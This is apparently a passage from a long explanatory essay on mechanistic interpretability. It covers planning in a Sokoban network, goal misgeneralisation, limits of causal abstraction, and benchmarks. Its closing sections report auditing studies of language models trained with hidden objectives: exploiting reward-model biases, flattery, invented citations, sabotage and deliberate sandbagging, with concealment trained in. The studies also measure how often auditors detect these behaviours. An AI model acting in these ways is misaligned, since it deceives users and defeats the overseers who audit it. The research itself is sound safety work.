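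The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box-movement channels and 82.5% with earlier probes for the same concept. For agent movement, the channels worked 53.2% of the time and the probes 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the probes relying on some channels that only correlate with the plan.

The kernels that extend a path are simple enough to write down. Take one row of squares, and let R(x) be the number in a box-right channel at square x. If the agent pushes a box right from x, the box lands on x + 1, and the agent may be able to push it right again. So a kernel that copies part of each number one square to the right extends a path forward from a box, and one that copies to the left extends a path backward from a target. Leaving out the network's other operations, the update is

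R(x) ← R(x) + f · R(x − 1) + k · R(x + 1)

where f and k are positive weights. Other kernels copy numbers from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn. These are weaker, so the network prefers to continue straight. In effect, the kernels contain part of the rules of Sokoban, although nobody programmed them in.

The same kernels let the network abandon a bad path. Walls produce negative numbers. When a path runs into a wall, these numbers spread back along the path and weaken it until an alternative takes over. In one level, the researchers forced the numbers at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They then tested cases from 512 levels where a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative number. Making that number positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% of cases in the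 channels for moves within about ten steps. In the channels for nearer moves, negative numbers have other functions, such as helping the network choose between routes.

### One plan from first square to move

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the agent's plan in a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going right and then down or down and then right.

1. **Marking the ends.** Kernels that read the board put positive numbers near the box and the target, in both the box-right and the box-down channels. On the box's own square, the two directions start out almost equally strong.
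2. **Extending the paths.** Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels lengthen both routes and the turning kernels bend them. Negative numbers at the target and at obstacles stop the paths from overshooting.
3. **Choosing a direction.** At each square, each direction's channel reinforces itself and suppresses the others. A toy version, with d for down and r for right, is d′ = 1.2d − 0.8r and r′ = 1.2r − 0.8d. If d starts at 1.0 and r at 0.9, they become 0.48 and 0.28 after one update, and about 0.35 and −0.05 after two. A small lead is therefore enough to eliminate the rival. In the real network, the box-down channel reinforces itself slightly more than the box-right channel does, which breaks the tie. The network settled on a direction for the box by the last tick of the second step.
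4. **Positioning the agent.** The agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so an agent-down channel copies the box-down path, shifted up by one square. The agent-movement channels also add the walk from the agent to the box.
5. **Picking the next move.** The plan now covers many squares, but only the agent's current square matters for the next move. One set of next-action channels isolates the direction planned for that square. A second set spreads it over the whole grid, and the final layers turn it into a move.

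Taufeeque and colleagues describe the last two steps for the network in general, not for this level. The evidence for the final step is very strong, because editing either set of next-action channels changed the move as intended about 99% of the time. In a separate test of the third step, they deleted the connections between the box-down and box-right channels, and both routes stayed active.

### Short routes for an indirect reason

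This is good evidence that the network plans its moves using the positions of boxes, targets and walls, as a competent player would to solve the level. The mechanism also explains why the network fails on some larger boards. It was trained on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls, and on larger ones the numbers along a path fade after 10–15 squares. It could solve a zigzag level only up to a size of 15 × 15. When the researchers multiplied the relevant kernels by 1.2, it solved such levels up to 25 × 25. Because this repair was derived from the explanation, its success is a stricter test of the explanation than another correlation would be.

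The training reward also subtracted 0.1 points for every step, which favored shorter routes. The path channels do not record a route's length, but the network usually chooses shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this by starting the network with two partial routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer route needed three more squares instead of two.

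The network usually gets the right result by relying on something that tends to accompany a short route, just as the nursing screener relied on the name of the college. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign, which seems fair, since it would be hard to notice in ordinary play and they had to plant an unusual memory to expose it.

Even this account is incomplete. Besides the 21 unlabelled channels, the researchers cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan. The labels are also approximate. A linear formula based on the current board and the future moves predicted the box-movement channels with a correlation of 66.4% and the agent-movement channels with a correlation of 50.8%. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these as lower bounds because the real channels are not linear. They found similar channels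 and kernels in four more separately trained networks, but a network with a different design might solve Sokoban in another way. The account also does not prove that the network will solve any particular level.

### An agent that went to the corner

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a mouse agent rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the mazes varied but the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

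The reward itself was correct. If R is the reward for reaching the cheese and R′ is an imaginary reward for reaching the corner, then in every training maze

R(route) = R′(route)

so training gave the network no reason to prefer one goal over the other. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn whichever is easier in such cases. More varied training can help. In a platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end, the agent learned to run right and often missed the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

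Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5 × 5 region at the top right, and its behaviour was more mixed. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close, even when distance was measured in a straight line through walls, although only walking distance should matter.

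About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. The researchers moved the cheese around a maze, looked at pictures of the channels, and saw that the high activations in 11 of them moved with the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from a different maze. This changed the most likely move at the square where the two routes diverge in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

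This suggests that the channels affect the agent mainly through the location of the cheese, but a broader test supported that less well. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the move probabilities by 1.26% with the cheese at a random location and by 0.88% with it in the same place. Most of the effect in that test therefore came from something other than the cheese's location.

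Editing the channels could still redirect the agent. The researchers chose a location and set the matching number in channel 55, one of 32,768 in the layer, to 5.5. The agent often went to that location and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for locations far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese at a location attracted the agent more strongly than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

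The agent's attraction to the top-right corner is much less well understood. Adding a vector for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. Behaviour alone shows that the network fails the standard of reaching the cheese. Studying its internals also shows that the network represents the cheese and can act on it, so it probably doesn't fail simply because it can't detect the cheese. The study doesn't explain how the corner's attraction overrides the cheese's, which is what makes the mapping unsound.

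More recent research tries to predict such failures from how an agent was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and reports that its method fits their behaviour well. Designers could use such predictions to anticipate an agent's failures without finding its "cheese" channels, though the predictions would not identify which computation to repair.

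### A winning move that the last layer drops

A planning algorithm found inside a network does not necessarily decide the network's action. Erik Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that a transformer from Leela Chess Zero, a much larger system than the Sokoban network, represents future moves and uses them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to the same transformer to see which move it would have chosen at each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not.

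They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The network's look-ahead worked much as it did in puzzles it solved, though with somewhat weaker effects. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, a separate output that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the correct move higher. The network still tended to choose quiet moves over sacrifices and other forcing moves. In 63.4% of cases, the correct move still ranked first just before the final MLP.

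Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safety. When they steered the network to respond less to the opponent's threats, it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had missed and fail 129 it had solved. The steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so steering must do more than stop the last layers from overriding a finished answer. The safety explanation is plausible, but the researchers have not found the mechanism behind the preference.

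They also checked whether the network was just doing what it was trained to do. Leela is trained to match the results of a search through future positions, and on the forgotten puzzles that search would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the network falls short of its own training target. But on puzzles it does solve, its final layer makes the engine's search more efficient, so removing that layer's influence everywhere would be a poor remedy.

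In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced moves through another Leela network. They used sparse replacements for its MLPs and also for its attention components, which attribution graphs usually leave unexplained. In one position, the network assigned a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that was immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's lower probability to features that overrated a defensive concern involving another pawn.

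Because chess has exact rules, a computer could also check the feature labels. One feature appeared to mark squares from which the opponent's queen threatened checkmate in one move. The label was right for 67.0% of the squares where the feature was active, but the feature was active on only 10.0% of the squares that fit the label.

### Why language models are harder

The Sokoban network is unusually easy to interpret because its memory is laid out like the board. After correcting for a shift of a square or two, researchers can tell which square an activation concerns from its position. The network also applies the same kernels to every square, so an explanation of one kernel covers every level, whereas an attribution graph covers only one prompt. The agent has only four moves, and researchers can investigate why it went left by changing a single wall in the level.

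A language model has no such layout. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used 3,000 recorded runs just to train a decoder for one agent's plans. The decoder had to predict all the actions at once, because one that predicted them in sequence could have built a plausible plan from its own earlier guesses. Aghzal and colleagues point out that most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent on a live website has neither a narrow task nor fixed inputs, and most of its users could not give it a standard nearly as clear as "solve the level."

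## Mathematical limits on identifying a mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues explained the Sokoban network with an algorithm that extends paths from boxes and targets until they meet. An algorithm correctly describes a network only if the network's internal values behave as the algorithm's steps do. Causal abstraction defines this relation formally. Researchers have used it to study how many different algorithms can fit the same network, and usually more than one can. Without restrictions on how an algorithm's steps are matched to the network's internal values, almost any algorithm that gives the right answers fits.

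### When an algorithm describes a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory for neural networks. A researcher first hypothesizes that the network implements a simple algorithm. For example, a network that adds three numbers might first compute s = a + b and then output s + c. She then proposes an alignment, which matches each variable in the algorithm to its own group of activations and gives a rule for translating those activations into the variable's value. The alignment can leave out some activations. She tests it with interchange interventions, which patch the network's activations and the algorithm's matching variables in parallel.

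The inputs 1, 2, 3 give an s of 3 and a total of 6, while 4, 5, 6 give an s of 9 and a total of 15. If she runs the algorithm on 1, 2, 3 but sets s to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. She then copies the network's activations aligned with s from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 2, 3. If the network also outputs 12, it passes. An output of 6 would suggest that the copied activations have no effect, and 15 would suggest that they carry the whole total.

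One pass is weak evidence, though, because another algorithm also predicts 12. The network might instead compute t = b + c and then a + t, with the copied activations holding t. The inputs 4, 5, 6 give t = 11, and 1 + 11 is also 12. Copying from a run on 4, 5, 7 would distinguish the two algorithms, since (a + b) + c predicts 12 and a + (b + c) predicts 13.

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

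accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap]

Here N is the number of swaps, and 1[…] is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. Researchers can test every swap only for very small problems; for a language model, they can test only a sample. Geiger and colleagues work through a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each pair. There are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose an input and one run to copy from, and 81³ = 531,441 ways if each variable is copied from a different run.

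### Learning the alignment

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so matching it to a group of them often fails. Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for a better set of axes. The researcher picks an algorithm, a layer and a number of dimensions k for the variable. The method then rotates the activation h with a matrix R, swaps the first k numbers and rotates back:

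z = R h

z′ = the first k numbers of z from the other run, followed by the rest of z

h′ = R⁻¹ z′

The rest of the network runs on h′. Training adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to minimise

−Σ log p(algorithm's answer | h′)

The researcher then measures accuracy on pairs of inputs not used in training. A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions the variable needs.

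In a network trained on the equality task, the search found a perfect alignment, although no alignment with groups of neurons had worked. A second experiment, on whether one word's meaning entails another's, also gave a perfect alignment. But the researchers then found that the pattern that seemed to represent this relation could be split into representations of the individual words, so perfect accuracy had not shown that the network represented the relation as a single thing.

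### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to check the possible explanations one by one. They trained the networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

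One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 made no errors. For each of these 85 circuits, they listed every labelling of the neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also searched for places where the network might implement either of two candidate algorithms, and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

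As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four functions did not reduce it further.

XOR has only four input combinations, so an explanation can easily match it by luck. A richer behaviour should rule out more candidates, but the problem seems to persist in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the input led the search to circuits with different structures that were functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative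 circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This makes difficult decisions harder to study, because a model is more likely to be unsure about them.

### Why an unrestricted map fits almost any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to new axes can be any reversible function. They proved that almost any network then fits any algorithm for its task perfectly. The theorem has five assumptions:

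- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The network that adds three numbers shows how the proof works.

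1. Every input has its own activation, so the activation for 4, 5, 6 is enough to identify that input and therefore to work out that s is 9.
2. The map can turn each activation into a list of new numbers, each of which identifies the input by itself, like a serial number. There are enough real numbers to do this for every input. The researcher assigns one number in the list to s.
3. Swapping that number from 4, 5, 6 into the list for 1, 2, 3 creates a mixed list that no real input produces. The map is therefore still free to turn this list back into any unused activation.
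4. The mixed list identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would output after the swap, which is 12.
5. Some unused activation makes the network output 12, perhaps one very close to the activation for 3, 4, 5. The map turns the mixed list into that activation.

Doing this for every mixed list gives an interchange accuracy of 100%. The same construction works for a + (b + c), or for an algorithm that needlessly multiplies a by 7 and later divides by 7. The map carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to produce the output that the map has chosen. The assumption that the network gives the right answers is still needed because the map cannot change runs without a swap.

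The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used the task of choosing the indirect object in a sentence, with an algorithm that records the order in which the names appear. Their most flexible maps reached near-perfect accuracy even in language models whose weights were still random. These maps also matched the algorithm to models with 31 million and 70 million parameters that never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because the models don't give the right answers. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

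### Ways to narrow the choice

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, though these would miss any non-linear representations in larger models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the restriction some support, reporting that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Small recurrent networks, however, do have non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

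Linear maps can also find mechanisms that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. An earlier benchmark had suggested that the model might use a variable for carrying the one, as people do, but rotations had failed to find it. When the researchers allowed one extra linear step on just two of the rotated coordinates, the swaps worked well. In a successful swap, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 changes the answer from 91 to 81.

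The map had joined two directions that the model does not seem to connect. Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while moving along the other changed the answer by ten. Removing both lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly relied on them. This resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found, except that here the direction that changes the output can be one the model normally uses. In Pythia-1b, the same method made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject determined whether the verb was plural.

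Another remedy is to test the alignment on new kinds of input, where a map that works like a lookup table should fail. The map did fail in the experiment on indirect objects, where interchange accuracy was low on test sentences with names absent from training. But the new inputs have to differ enough from the training inputs. The misleading carry variable passed a test on held-out sums because the two directions it joined were present in those sums too.

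*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defends a version of this remedy. It compares the 2025 theorem to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. The paper accepts the loose definition, since even a contrived map lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts, but argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, a child who has a general method for comparing pairs of shapes and faces should also be able to use it on arrows.

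Researchers could also accept that several explanations are equally good. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. For judging soundness, having several explanations is acceptable as long as they agree about which considerations matter. The hospital needs to know whether its screening network uses the name of an applicant's college, but not whether it checks her licence before or after her experience. Two explanations that fit all of this year's applications could differ on whether the network uses the college name.

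### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would identify the right mechanism, because several candidates can be equally simple and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different explanation. The simplest explanation is also very hard to find. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLPs, which allow 2¹⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶, possible circuits even before considering the connections between them.

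A clever method might find a circuit without checking every candidate. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, proves that many versions of this search are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, meaning that under standard assumptions no method can solve every case in a reasonable time. Many remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. Some more modest questions about circuits can be solved efficiently.

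These results concern the hardest cases, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. They still explain why practical tools such as ACDC rely on heuristics and usually can't rule out a circuit smaller than the one they return.

### Why "never" is harder to establish than "here"

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its network acts on the name of an applicant's college. Write action(x) for the decision on application x, and action(x; college → v) for the decision after changing only the college to v. The two claims it might make are:

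acted on the college here: action(x; college → v) ≠ action(x) for this x and some v

never acts on the college: action(x; college → v) = action(x) for every x and every v

One example can establish that the network acted on the college. If changing the college's name on the form turns an invitation into a rejection, the name affected that decision, and showing this doesn't require an alignment. Showing where the network represents the college is harder, as the example of the misleading carry variable shows.

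Testing examples cannot prove that the network never acts on the college unless the tests cover every possible application. If the hospital tests 3,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no effect, it can be 95% confident only that the college matters in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 applications of that kind. If the college mattered in 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no effect in all 3,000 tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This limit may not hold for unusual applications, or for next year's if the mix of applicants changes.

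Looking inside the network doesn't remove this difficulty. If deleting the direction that represents the college changes no decisions, the network might normally use that direction but compensate when it is missing. For the same reason, Sutter and colleagues treat their ablation of the carry directions as strong evidence, not proof, that the model doesn't use them. Finding an algorithm that fits the network and ignores the college doesn't prove that the network ignores it either, because another that uses the college might fit equally well. Even an interchange accuracy of 99% leaves 1% of swaps unexplained, and the college could matter in those.

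It is easy to show that the e-mail assistant never uses the hour of the day, because the hour does not appear in the formulas for its logits. This argument covers every possible message without testing any. A similar argument for a real network would have to start from its weights.

### Turning a mechanism into a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used explanations of how small transformers work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The transformers were trained to output the largest number in a short list. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list, but there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A proof is compact if it needs much less computation than running the network on all of them.

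An explanation of a network's mechanism makes it possible to prove that the network is right on every input, because it divides the proof into parts. Suppose a network finds the largest of four numbers by paying most attention to it and copying it to the output. Researchers can then calculate from the weights the least that the largest number adds to the right answer's lead and the most that each other number can take away. If the largest adds at least 5 and the other three take away at most 1 each, the right answer wins by at least 2 on every list. A vaguer explanation might only show that the others take away at most 2 each. The lower bound on the lead is then 5 − 6 = −1, and the proof fails even if the network never makes a mistake. The strength of the guarantee therefore also measures how well the researchers understand the mechanism.

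The same example shows why the method is hard to scale. Real weights contain many small irregularities that fit no known pattern. These may largely cancel out in practice, but a proof must cover the worst case, in which they all favor the wrong answer. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle. Even for transformers with one layer, no MLPs and no rescaling steps, they could not shorten the part of the proof that covers copying by much.

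Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues wrote compact proofs for networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and were about three times faster than checking every input. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a more limited guarantee that a given circuit stays faithful when the input changes slightly.

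An accuracy guarantee covers whether a network's actions meet the specification, not which considerations drive them. To show that the screening network ignores the college, the hospital would need to prove separately that changing the college can never alter the decision. The small irregularities would also be an obstacle to that proof. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. That might work for larger networks, but such estimates could not show that the college never affects a decision.

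## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known in advance

Nobody can yet prove that an explanation of a large network is correct, but researchers can measure how often a method finds the right explanation by testing it on networks whose mechanism they already know. A good fit doesn't show that an explanation is right, because thousands of explanations can fit even a tiny XOR network perfectly.

The hospital could test its auditors this way. It could train one copy of its screening network to judge applicants by the name of their college and another to judge them by licence and experience, then ask the auditors which is which. It needs both copies because an auditor who accuses every network of using the college would pass a test that included only the first.

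Researchers set up these tests by compiling a program into a network's weights, by collecting tasks that earlier work has explained, or by training a model to have a behaviour that the auditors don't know about. Compiling determines the mechanism itself, but training a behaviour into a model doesn't determine how the weights produce it.

### Compiling a program into weights

In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. Because researchers have the program, they know what every component computes. But compiled weights are very different from trained ones. Most are zero, and each variable has its own place in the residual stream, so an interpretability method could work on a compiled model and fail on a trained one.

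InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, uses networks that are closer to real models because their weights are learned. Training rewards a network for responding to interchange interventions as the chosen program would, and penalises any effect from components outside the intended circuit.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a network of this type with a known circuit for choosing the indirect object in a sentence. Each search method gave every edge a score, and the researchers calculated how often an edge in the true circuit scored higher than an edge outside it. Random scores should give about 0.5 and gave 0.44 in this test. Attribution patching scored 0.73 to 0.78 in its simplest form and 0.81 with the better version of integrated gradients.

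Patching every edge exactly scored only 0.28, although attribution patching is a fast approximation to it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran the exact method on too few examples, because it is slow, and that measuring one edge at a time misses the combined effects of several edges. On GPT-2 small, exact patching found the circuits that best reproduced the model's behaviour. One network is too few for a firm ranking, but a method that finds circuits that reproduce behaviour well is not necessarily good at finding the true circuit.

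### A benchmark of familiar tasks

Only a small part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses a network with a known circuit. Most of the benchmark uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four tasks: choosing the indirect object, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. Nobody knows the true mechanism in these models, so the benchmark scores methods by how well their results predict the effects of interventions.

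One track of the benchmark is for circuits. A method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the two scores are

performance ratio = ∫ f(k) dk

distance from the model = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The scores differ because some components work against the right answer, like the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Leaving them out can push f above 1, which improves the performance ratio but increases the distance from the model.

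Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance any method achieved was 0.01 for the indirect object task and 0.18 for the harder science questions, compared with 0.74 for random circuits on both. Methods that kept or removed whole components did worse than methods that chose single edges. These scores overstate how well the methods work, because the integrals give equal weight to every proportion of edges, and circuits with under 1% of the edges, the only ones a person could hope to read, make up just 1% of the range.

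The other track asks where a model represents a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list of options. Researchers propose an algorithm that uses the variable, and methods compete to find the part of an activation that behaves like it under interchange interventions. Here are the average accuracies across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

| Unit to swap | Position of the right answer | Carrying the one | Country of a city |
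|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 77 | 54 | 58 |
| Plain neurons | 66 | 47 | 53 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 58 | 38 | 50 |
| Principal components | 53 | 37 | 48 |
| The whole activation | 46 | 35 | 47 |

A "neuron" here is any single number in an activation, and principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The same procedure learned which units to swap for neurons, autoencoder features and principal components, so the comparison between these three is fair. The autoencoder features did no better than the neurons, and usually did worse. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it alone used the proposed algorithm to construct its directions as well as to select them.

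The "right answer" in this track is the researchers' own hypothesis, which may be false. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have no variable for carrying the one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues later found a misleading map for that variable, so a higher score on this track can come from a worse explanation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved the variable scores in a follow-up contest. Without a test on new kinds of input, that improvement could be progress or another case of a flexible map performing the algorithm itself. Combining several methods helped in the circuit track, where this objection does not apply.

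### A blind audit

Researchers can train even a large model to have a hidden objective, which gives them a known fact to check their findings against. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Language models often learn from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues first trained a language model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited others that this training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models rather than separate habits.

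Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective. This is good evidence that access matters but weak evidence that interpretability helps, because the successful teams also had the training data. In a follow-up without blinding, a simple semantic search of the training data was strongly competitive with the autoencoders.

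A human team can play such a game only once. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replayed it many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. In one run, an agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by questioning the model. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to success. But it developed the agents on this same game, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

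### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing tools on a single hidden behaviour is not enough to rank them, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

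The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that describe the model behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess, either with example answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or with those answers plus a penalty for confessing. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This criterion is generous, because an auditor of a real model would have to work out which guess to believe.

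| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Replies whose opening words the auditor dictates | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools need no access to the model's internals. They worked this well only when another model generated many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, none beat plain chat.

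The five tools that used activations were two types of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. On models that were trained on documents and not penalised for confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations without that penalty, and lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points on models that had been penalised for confessing. Averaged over all the models, their effect was close to zero.

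How a model had learned its secret affected the agent's success more than most of the tools did. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Interpretability did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone mentioned a specific law. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features for regulation and criticism of government. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the tools that only prompt the model. In another model, which cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming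 problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces relevant evidence but the investigator doesn't turn it into the right hypothesis, and a better investigator might narrow it.

Two other trials show that detecting a harmful model depends heavily on how well it conceals its behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, three of which would sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder game with ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. Prompting alone was not enough to identify them. Sparse autoencoders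 and probes looked promising only afterwards, when the researchers knew which models were underperforming. The game had only one team of auditors, so it could not yield a detection rate.

### Explanations of untrained networks

A network with random weights can also serve as a test, because it is known to have learned nothing. If a method finds as much in this network as in a trained one, its findings in the trained network are not evidence of learning.

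In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the weights of several Pythia language models and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new text were the ones that activated the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, descriptions of features from the randomised networks scored about as well as those from the trained one. When the researchers replaced every input token with fresh noise, scores fell almost to chance.

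A likely reason is that a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find features that detect single words. In later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens, while the random networks' features still responded to only one or a few, a difference the standard score did not measure.

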